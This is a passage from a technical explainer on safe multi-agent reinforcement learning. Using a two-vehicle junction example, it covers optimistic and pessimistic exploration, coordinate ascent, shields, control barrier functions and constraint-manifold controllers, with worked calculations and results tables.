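The same idea works at the junction if the two vehicles act as a single learner that chooses $x$ and $y$. After 200 joint fast trials with 40 collisions, the interval for $p$ runs from 0.104 to 0.296. The optimistic learner uses the lower end and chooses $x = y = 0.98$. Its estimated cost is $0.104 \times 0.96 = 0.1$, which equals the budget, and its estimated reward is 3.92. The reward estimate is correct, but the true expected cost is $0.2 \times 0.96 = 0.19$.

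Suppose the learner recalculates the interval after every crossing and a fifth of its joint fast trials continue to end in a collision. Its record then develops as follows:

| Joint fast trials so far | Crossings since trial 200 | Current expected cost | Total excess since trial 200 | Average excess per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0.192 | 0 | – |
| 2,000 | 2,800 | 0.118 | 83 | 0.030 |
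| 20,000 | 36,000 | 0.105 | 346 | 0.010 |
| 200,000 | 388,000 | 0.102 | 1,176 | 0.003 |

The excess, which is the expected number of collisions beyond the budget, keeps growing, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of trials in which both vehicles go fast. At each crossing, the excess is $xy$ times the gap between the true $p$ and the lower end of the interval. Both vehicles go fast with probability $xy$, so each trial in which they do adds that gap to the total, on average. After $n$ such trials the gap is $1.36/\sqrt{n}$, and the gaps sum to about $2.7\sqrt{n}$.

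The average violation therefore becomes negligible, but by the third row of the table the vehicles have had 346 more collisions than the roughly 3,600 the budget allows. That would be acceptable in a simulator but not on a real road. The calculation also ignores the possibility that, when the vehicles choose separately, both may use up the same remaining budget.

### Three buildings and one electricity price

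In Maddux and Kamgarpour's main experiment, three simulated buildings each tune a heat pump controller by choosing how strongly it reacts to the temperature, what temperature it aims for during the day and when it switches to its night setting. The hourly electricity price rises with the buildings' total consumption, so each building's bill depends on how much the others consume. Each building must also keep its largest night-time deviation from the target temperature below a limit set by its occupants.

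The comfort limit is a mild constraint for a game because it depends only on the building's own controller. The buildings' interests conflict only through the price, since one building can make another's heating more expensive but can't make its rooms colder. So each building's set of permitted settings stays fixed while it learns.

The buildings learned over 500 rounds of two simulated days each, which would take about two years and nine months in real buildings. Maddux and Kamgarpour compared the new algorithm with GPMW, a similar algorithm that ignores the constraint, and with random settings. In the one building whose results they show, the average night temperature stayed within the comfort range under the new algorithm but fell below it under GPMW. GPMW achieved a lower energy cost only because its settings were too cold. The new algorithm came close to the lowest possible cost within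 the comfort limit, which the researchers calculated by checking every setting.

The temperature curves are averages over 1,000 settings drawn from the building's learned distribution. The constraint applies to each setting separately, but the average temperature can be comfortable even if some settings are not.

A second test measured constraint violations directly. Three players, each with seven actions, played 1,000 rounds of randomly generated games with five contexts. The learner's total violation stopped growing after a few rounds, while algorithms that ignored the constraints kept violating them. The other two players chose actions at random, so the test doesn't show how the algorithm performs against opponents that are also learning.

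Maddux and Kamgarpour leave coupled constraints to future work. If the buildings also shared a limit on total power, a building could no longer tell from its own measurements whether a setting was feasible, because the same setting might be feasible one night and not the next, depending on how much power its neighbours used.

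## Safe exploration

Safe exploration requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agents use while learning is feasible. The optimistic learner in the previous section fails this requirement at its first crossing, where its expected cost is 0.19 against a budget of 0.1. A *pessimistic* learner uses only policies that are feasible under every model in its confidence set. It stays within the budget as long as that set contains the true dynamics, but it may never collect the data it needs.

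### When caution stops the learning

After 200 joint fast trials with 40 collisions, the highest plausible value of $p$ is 0.296, so the vehicles may only use policies with $xy \le 0.34$. If they choose independently, always going slow earns 3 and every other permitted policy earns less. Policies at the limit earn at most 2.85, with each vehicle going fast 58% of the time. A pessimistic pair that maximises reward will therefore always go slow. It never sees another joint fast crossing, so its upper bound on $p$ stays at 0.296, and it never finds the policy that earns 3.09.

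Let $k$ be the largest value of $xy$ that the vehicles can be sure is feasible. The best product policy that reaches this limit earns

$$3 - 2\sqrt{k} + 3k,$$

which is more than 3 only if $k > 4/9$. Since $k$ is 0.1 divided by the upper bound on $p$, that bound has to fall to 0.225. If the estimate stays at 0.2, this takes about 2,950 joint fast trials.

The vehicles can reach 2,950 trials safely if they accept a lower reward for a while. If they always use their whole allowance and recalculate it after every crossing, they need about 6,600 crossings and lose about 260 units of reward compared with always going slow. After that they earn more than 3, but they need roughly another 13,000 crossings to make up the loss. A designer could get the same behaviour by adding a bonus for informative actions. After 200 trials, a bonus of 0.45 per joint fast crossing would be just enough to make exploring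 worthwhile.

A shared coin removes the problem. The vehicles' expected reward is then 3 plus the probability that both go fast, so any permitted amount of fast driving raises it immediately. With the bound at 0.296, they can go fast together 34% of the time and earn an average of 3.34 while they learn about $p$.

Separate learners have the opposite problem. If vehicle 2 always goes slow, vehicle 1 can't produce a joint fast crossing however much it explores, so the vehicles' exploration has to be coordinated.

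### A safe policy to start from

Even before any trials, $p$ can be at most 1, so any policy with $xy \le 0.1$ is safe. The junction is unusual because going slow is harmless for every possible value of $p$. A drone with no data about its own motors has no such action. Even trying to hover might send it into a wall, and no policy is feasible under every conceivable model.

Alatur and colleagues therefore assume that the agents begin with a feasible joint policy. If the dynamics are known and there is only one constraint, the agents can compute such a policy by ignoring the reward and minimising the expected cost. This minimisation has no budget to satisfy, so a deterministic joint policy is enough, and the agents need no shared signal to follow it. At the junction, both agents might always go slow.

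A second method applies to agents with separate dynamics whose costs add up. Each agent looks for the policy that minimizes its largest cost. This works for a single budget, but the claim that it works for several seems to be wrong. Suppose a single agent has budgets of 0.1 and 0.9 and can choose between a policy with costs 0.3 and 0.3 and another with costs 0.1 and 0.9. The agent would pick the first policy, which exceeds the 0.1 budget, even though the second policy meets both budgets.

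If the dynamics are unknown, neither method is available. The starting policy has to come from another source, such as a cautious hand-written controller or an engineer who knows the system.

### One agent at a time

Given a feasible start, Alatur and colleagues use *coordinate ascent*, in which only one agent changes its policy in each round. With the dynamics known, a round goes as follows:

1. Each agent works out its best permitted reply while the others keep their policies fixed. This is a single-agent constrained problem, so the agent can solve it with existing methods. The reply has to be feasible and within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best possible.
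2. Each agent calculates how much it would gain by switching to that reply.
3. If the largest gain is more than $\varepsilon/2$, the agent with that gain switches and the others stay as they are. Otherwise the algorithm stops.

When the algorithm stops, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon/2$ by switching to its calculated reply, and no permitted reply is more than $\varepsilon/2$ better than the calculated one. The joint policy is therefore an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

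The algorithm must stop because every switch raises the game's potential by more than $\varepsilon/2$, and the potential is bounded. Any joint policy can be turned into any other by replacing the agents' policies one at a time. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, each replacement changes that agent's value, and so the potential, by at most $H$. With $n$ agents, the potential can therefore rise by at most $nH$, so there are at most $2nH/\varepsilon$ switches.

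Suppose both vehicles at the junction start at 0.5 and earn 2.75. Each would gain 0.25 by always going fast. If vehicle 1 wins the tie, the policy becomes $(1, 0.5)$, which uses the whole budget and earns 3. Vehicle 2 can't go faster without breaking the constraint, and neither vehicle would gain by slowing down, so the algorithm stops. The result is a constrained Nash equilibrium, but the proximal method in the previous section reaches 3.09 from the same start. Coordinate ascent takes the largest step it can for one agent, which leaves no budget for the other. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that it may not find the equilibrium with the highest potential. Like the proximal method, it never leaves "both slow" if the vehicles start there.

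### Why one infeasible step can be a trap

Many single-agent solvers allow small constraint violations. Alatur and colleagues warn that coordinate ascent may get stuck at an infeasible policy if it uses such a solver.

Suppose the vehicles are at $(0.5, 0.625)$. Vehicle 1's best permitted reply is 0.8, but its solver overshoots and returns 0.82, which raises the expected cost to 0.1025. To get back within the budget, vehicle 1 would have to drop to 0.8 or vehicle 2 to about 0.61. Either change lowers the reward, and the algorithm accepts only changes that raise it, so it stops and returns a policy that breaks the constraint.

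Telling the agents to repair violations first would not always be enough. In the earlier example with a third vehicle, if all three go fast, none of them can restore feasibility alone. An algorithm that changes one policy at a time needs to avoid such joint policies.

### How much experience safety costs

When the dynamics are unknown, the agents estimate each gain by running the old and new joint policies. With two agents, two steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each policy has to run for about 139,000 episodes according to the theorem, and there may be 160 rounds. Checking gains would then take some 67 million episodes, not counting those the single-agent solvers use.

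The solvers account for the largest part of the bound. Alatur and colleagues consider two of them. The first has a simulator that can start from any state, so mistakes made there harm nobody. The second learns only by acting and must use feasible policies throughout. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the leading terms are:

| | With a simulator | With safe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Samples needed | $\dfrac{n\,S\,H^8 \sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^3 \zeta^2}$ | $\dfrac{n\,S^2 H^{10} \sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^5 c^2}$ |
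| Effect of halving $\varepsilon$ | 8 times as many | 32 times as many |
| Effect of doubling $H$ | 256 times as many | 1,024 times as many |
| Effect of doubling $S$ | twice as many | 4 times as many |

Here $n$ is the number of agents, $S$ the number of states, $H$ the number of steps and $A_i$ the number of actions available to agent $i$. The action counts add up rather than multiply because only one agent learns at a time.

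The Slater constant $\zeta$ is the slack that the strong Slater condition guarantees each agent. When they use the simulator, the agents must know $\zeta$ in advance. The constant $c \le \zeta$ is the slack in the policies the agents actually have available. For any feasible policies of the other agents, each agent must be able to produce a policy whose expected cost is at most $\alpha - c$.

At the junction, both numbers are 0.1. If the most cautious policy vehicle 1 knew went fast a quarter of the time, its expected cost could reach 0.05 when vehicle 2 always goes fast. Then $c$ would be 0.05, and the bound for safe exploration would be four times as large.

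With three states, two steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $c = \zeta$, the second formula is 1,200 times the first. Some of the difference arises because the problem is harder, but some seems to come from how the second solver works.

That solver is based on DOPE ("doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration"), a single-agent algorithm that Bura and colleagues published in 2022. DOPE uses optimistic estimates of reward to encourage exploration and pessimistic estimates of cost to stay safe. It must be given a policy with slack and that policy's expected cost. Its guarantee bounds total regret over many episodes, whereas coordinate ascent needs one good policy. To find one, Alatur and colleagues collect all the policies that DOPE uses, run each many more times and keep the one with the highest average reward. The number of policies and the number of test runs per policy both grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$,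 so a single call takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes. The number of rounds adds another factor of $1/\varepsilon$.

Testing every policy looks unnecessary. With high probability, they are all feasible, so none has a higher reward than the best feasible policy. If their average shortfall from that best reward is at most half of what the agents can tolerate, at least half of the policies are good enough. Ten policies picked at random would then include a good one with probability over 99.9%, and the agents would have to test only those ten. The whole bound should then grow as $1/\varepsilon^3$, the same as with a simulator. In the conference version, Alatur and colleagues leave open whether the order $1/\varepsilon^5$ can be improved or reflects the difficulty of the problem, and this argument suggests that it can be improved.

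Both solvers handle only one constraint. Alatur and colleagues attribute this limit to the existing single-agent algorithms rather than to coordinate ascent, which would work with any solver that returns feasible policies.

### Two agents on a grid

The main experiment has two agents on a four-by-four grid. Both start in the bottom left corner and have six steps to reach a target worth 10. Two other cells are worth 1 and 2. The agents share the sum of their rewards. They collide, at a cost of 1, whenever they are both in any cell other than the start or the target. The budget is 0.1 expected collisions.

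The agents began with a policy that never led to a collision. Within five rounds of coordinate ascent, neither could gain by changing its own policy, and the expected cost had risen to about 0.1. In the final policy, agent 1 always takes the same route. 90% of the time, agent 2 takes a route that avoids agent 1's route, and the other 10% of the time it takes one that crosses it. One of the policies that solve the dual problem leads to a collision every time.

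This illustrates the duality gap well, but it doesn't test safe exploration, because the agents knew the transitions. Nobody has shown how many episodes the learning version needs in practice.

In a second experiment, also with known transitions, eight agents earn more when more of them choose the same action. They start in a "safe" or an "unsafe" state with equal probability and take two steps. In the unsafe state, they incur a cost of 1 if more than half of them choose the same action at the first step. The budget is 0.5. As described, this budget can't restrict the agents, because they start in the unsafe state only half the time and their expected cost can never exceed 0.5. Yet Alatur and colleagues report that the constraint makes the agents spread over two actions, so the description is probably incomplete. They also note in the conference version that the game may not be a Markov potential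 game, in which case the convergence theorem wouldn't apply.

### Shields

Coordinate ascent needs no model of the dynamics but takes very many episodes. Engineers often know a good deal about their system's dynamics, and several methods use that knowledge to check actions before the agents carry them out, so the learning algorithm can propose any action. These methods usually enforce a limit at every step rather than on the average.

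A *shield* is a monitor between the agents and the environment that checks each joint action and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues proposed shields for multi-agent learning in 2021. To build one, the designer needs a model of which states each joint action can lead to, but not their probabilities. At the junction, it's enough to know that $p$ is above zero. If both vehicles choose to go fast, the shield makes one of them go slow.

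A central shield has to see every agent's chosen action before any agent acts. Li and Azizan cite work by Melcer and colleagues on splitting a central shield into parts. Splitting it can be restrictive when the agents don't communicate. If each vehicle at the junction has its own shield and can't see what the other is choosing, at least one of them must always go slow, and someone again has to decide which.

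According to Alatur and colleagues, agents with shield-type protection met their safety constraints and earned high rewards in experiments, but there is no proof that they reach an equilibrium. Part of the difficulty is that a shield changes what the agents learn. If the shield always overrides vehicle 1's choice to go fast, vehicle 1 gets the same reward whatever it chooses, so it has no reason to learn to slow down and may always depend on the shield.

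### Control barrier functions

Robots and vehicles move continuously, and an engineer can often write their motion as

$$\dot s = f(s) + G(s)\,u,$$

where $\dot s$ is the rate at which the state changes, $u$ is the control input, such as a motor command, $f$ describes how the system moves without any input, and $G$ describes the effect of the input. Such a system is *control-affine*. A *control barrier function* $b(s)$ is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. The controller requires that

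$$\dot b \ge -\kappa\, b$$

for some constant $\kappa > 0$, so the system may approach the edge only ever more slowly.

For example, suppose a robot drives towards a wall at speed $u$ and must stay at least 1 metre away. If $d$ is its distance from the wall, then $b = d - 1$ and $\dot b = -u$, so the condition is $u \le \kappa(d-1)$. With $\kappa = 0.5$ per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 metres per second when 5 metres away and up to 0.5 metres per second when 2 metres away. If the learned policy outputs a higher speed, the controller uses the closest speed that satisfies the condition. With more dimensions and obstacles, the controller finds the closest permitted action by solving a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, at every time step.

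When two robots drive towards each other, the gap between them shrinks at the sum of their speeds, so the condition limits $u_1 + u_2$. If each robot uses the whole allowance, they approach twice as fast as permitted. The same double use of a shared budget caused problems for MACPO, but here it could lead to a collision within seconds. The robots can avoid this by agreeing to take half the allowance each.

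The designer must know $f$ and $G$ to check the condition. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that newer methods learn the barrier function with a neural network. These methods perform well on navigation tasks but generally lose the formal guarantee, because a learned function may be positive in unsafe states.

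### Learning the safe region

A barrier function is only useful if the designer already knows a region in which the agents can stay safe. In Li and Azizan's method, the agents find such a region, the controlled invariant set, while learning the task. Each agent has a *safety policy*, trained only to keep the team as far from violations as possible, and a *task policy*, trained to earn reward.

In the exact version of the method, the agents first improve their safety policies one at a time. If each of $n$ agents has $C$ actions, this requires checking $Cn$ actions per state instead of all $C^n$ joint actions. For ten agents with five actions each, that is 50 instead of nearly ten million. However, the agents may find only part of the true safe region. Suppose two robots carrying a plank are heading for a hole. They can avoid it by turning together, but if only one turns, they drop the plank,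 which is just as bad. If both plan to go straight, neither can make the plan safer by changing only its own action, so the method may wrongly treat the position as having no safe option.

The task policies come next. Inside the region found so far, an agent may choose any action from which the team could still recover by switching to its safety policies. The agents again choose in turn, so each knows the earlier agents' decisions and can't use up the same safety margin. Outside the region, every agent follows its safety policy. Li and Azizan prove that this procedure converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium.

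The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, and the procedure requires the agents to look up the next state before they act, using a function $f$ that gives it for every state and joint action. The junction doesn't fit this model because the same joint action can end in either a collision or a safe crossing.

There is also an awkward detail in how the method measures safety. With $h(x) \ge 0$ for safe states, the printed value of a state is the minimum over time of

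$$\gamma_h^{\,t+1}\, h(x_t),$$

where $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor below 1. If a policy keeps $h$ at 1 forever and $\gamma_h = 0.9$, the terms are 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, and they approach zero. Every state from which the team stays safe forever therefore has a value of exactly zero, whether it is close to danger or far from it. A small error in estimating this value could make a perfectly safe state look unsafe, or hide the difference between a wide margin and a narrow one. Li and Azizan mention that other authors include an extra term, $(1-\gamma_h)h(x)$, and that their procedure also works with such versions. With a learned value function, the extra term seems worth having.

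For larger problems, Li and Azizan approximate the procedure with neural networks in an algorithm called MADAC (multi-agent dual actor-critic). They report much higher rewards and fewer violations than existing methods on safe multi-agent benchmarks, though this is a weaker result than no violations. The exact procedure starts with an empty safe region, and they describe the known region as imperfect and potentially very small early on. If the agents have to learn the region by acting in the real world, they have the least protection at the start, when they know the least about it.

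Li and Azizan advise against learning the safe region before the task when neural networks are involved, even though that order would seem safer. Agents that pursue a task visit different states from agents that only try to stay safe, so the safety estimates would be poor in the states that the task policies visit.

### Constraint manifolds

Guo and colleagues separate the two jobs more strictly. A learned planner gives each agent a nearby waypoint every eight time steps, and a fixed controller drives the agent towards it without collisions. The controller works from the first episode, so agents avoid collisions however poor the planner's waypoints are early in training.

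The controller turns each safety limit into an equation. If $h(s) \le 0$ means safe, it adds a *slack variable* $\mu \ge 0$ and requires

$$h(s) + \mu = 0.$$

The states and slacks that satisfy this equation form a surface, the *constraint manifold*, and every point on it is safe. The controller keeps the system on the surface with an input made up of three parts:

$$\begin{bmatrix} u \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J^{\dagger}\psi \;-\; \rho J^{\dagger}\big(h(s)+\mu\big) \;+\; B\,u_{\text{ref}}.$$

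The first part cancels $\psi$, the motion off the surface that the agent didn't cause. The second pulls the system back with strength $\rho$ if it has drifted off. The third keeps only the part of the movement towards the waypoint, $u_{\text{ref}}$, that runs along the surface. The matrix $J$ describes how the inputs affect the left side of the equation, $J^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse, and the columns of $B$ are the directions that keep the equation satisfied.

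For the robot and the wall, the slack is $\mu = d - 1$. The controller changes the slack at a rate $\alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu$, where $\alpha(\mu)$ is zero when the slack is zero. If $\alpha(\mu) = \mu$ and $u_\mu$ lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the robot can approach the wall at no more than $0.5(d-1)$, the same limit as with the barrier function. Guo and colleagues use an exponential function for $\alpha$ instead. This controller is faster to compute because its formula gives the action directly, without an optimisation problem at each step. Guo and colleagues estimate that 200,000 training iterations on one graphics processor take 9.4 hours with this controller and 136.8 hours with a barrier function and a quadratic program. The comparison covers only computing time, so it doesn't show which controller is safer.

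### What the guarantee assumes

Guo and colleagues prove that if every agent starts in a safe position and uses the controller, no agent ever breaks a limit. The designer must know each agent's equations of motion, and an agent's input may affect only its own movement. Each agent must observe the positions and velocities of its neighbours. An agent must not touch more limits at once than the number of directions in which it can steer, which is two on a flat surface. The motors must be strong enough to carry out the action the formula requires.

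The distance that the agents keep includes room to brake,

$$\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is the speed at which they approach each other and $a$ is how hard they can brake together. If two robots close at 2 metres per second and each can brake at 1 metre per second squared, then $a = 2$ and they need 1 metre. On a wet floor where they brake half as hard, they would need 2 metres, but a controller with the old value would still leave 1. The same is true if one of the two fails to brake. So this method doesn't remove the problem of unknown dynamics. It relies on someone having measured them correctly.

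The proof also seems to need the neighbour's acceleration, but its assumptions let agents observe only positions and velocities. The braking distance depends on speed, so its rate of change depends on the neighbour's acceleration, which may in turn depend on what the first agent is doing at that moment.

The tests cover six simulated navigation tasks, each with three agents. Four take place on a plane, and two use drones in three dimensions. In the table, an agent counts as safe if it breaks no limit during the episode, and as successful if it also reaches its goal. "No protection" means the agents head straight for their goals.

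| Task | Safe: no protection | Safe: controller only | Safe: with planner | Successful: controller only | Successful: with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over goals | 32.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 49.2% | 87.3% |
| Fixed goals | 62.4% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 71.0% | 71.9% |
| Form a line | 33.3% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 48.2% | 85.8% |
| Bicycle dynamics | 61.0% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 54.7% | 64.7% |
| Simplified drones | 74.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 42.9% | 93.7% |
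| Realistic drones | 74.2% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 94.9% | 99.2% |

The controller prevents most collisions by itself, but agents that use it without a planner often get stuck. In the bicycle task, the controller alone lowers the success rate from 59.2% without protection to 54.7%. The planner mostly solves this, although with fixed goals it adds less than one percentage point to the success rate.

The planner also makes the agents safer. In the first task, it reduces the share of agents that break a limit from 2.4% to 0.2%. The theorem gives no reason to expect this improvement, since a controller that guaranteed safety whatever the planner did would leave no violations to prevent. Part of the measured safety therefore comes from learned behaviour, which keeps the agents out of situations that the controller can't handle.

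Guo and colleagues give four reasons for the remaining violations. The proof assumes continuous time, while the simulation runs in discrete steps. Each agent considers only its three nearest neighbours. In a crowd, an agent may reach more limits than it can satisfy at once. Agents' estimates of each other's states also contain errors. During training, fewer than 2% of agents broke a limit, whereas methods that had to learn safety were unsafe early on.

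The same policies worked with up to 21 agents or obstacles, and the safety rates stayed close to 100%. These rates are per agent, which matters more as teams grow. If each of 21 agents independently had a 99.8% chance of staying safe, they would all stay safe in about 96% of episodes.

Guo and colleagues consider the method less suitable for tasks with a lot of physical contact, such as carrying objects. When several robots push one payload, its movement depends on all of them, so the assumption that each agent controls only its own movement does not hold.
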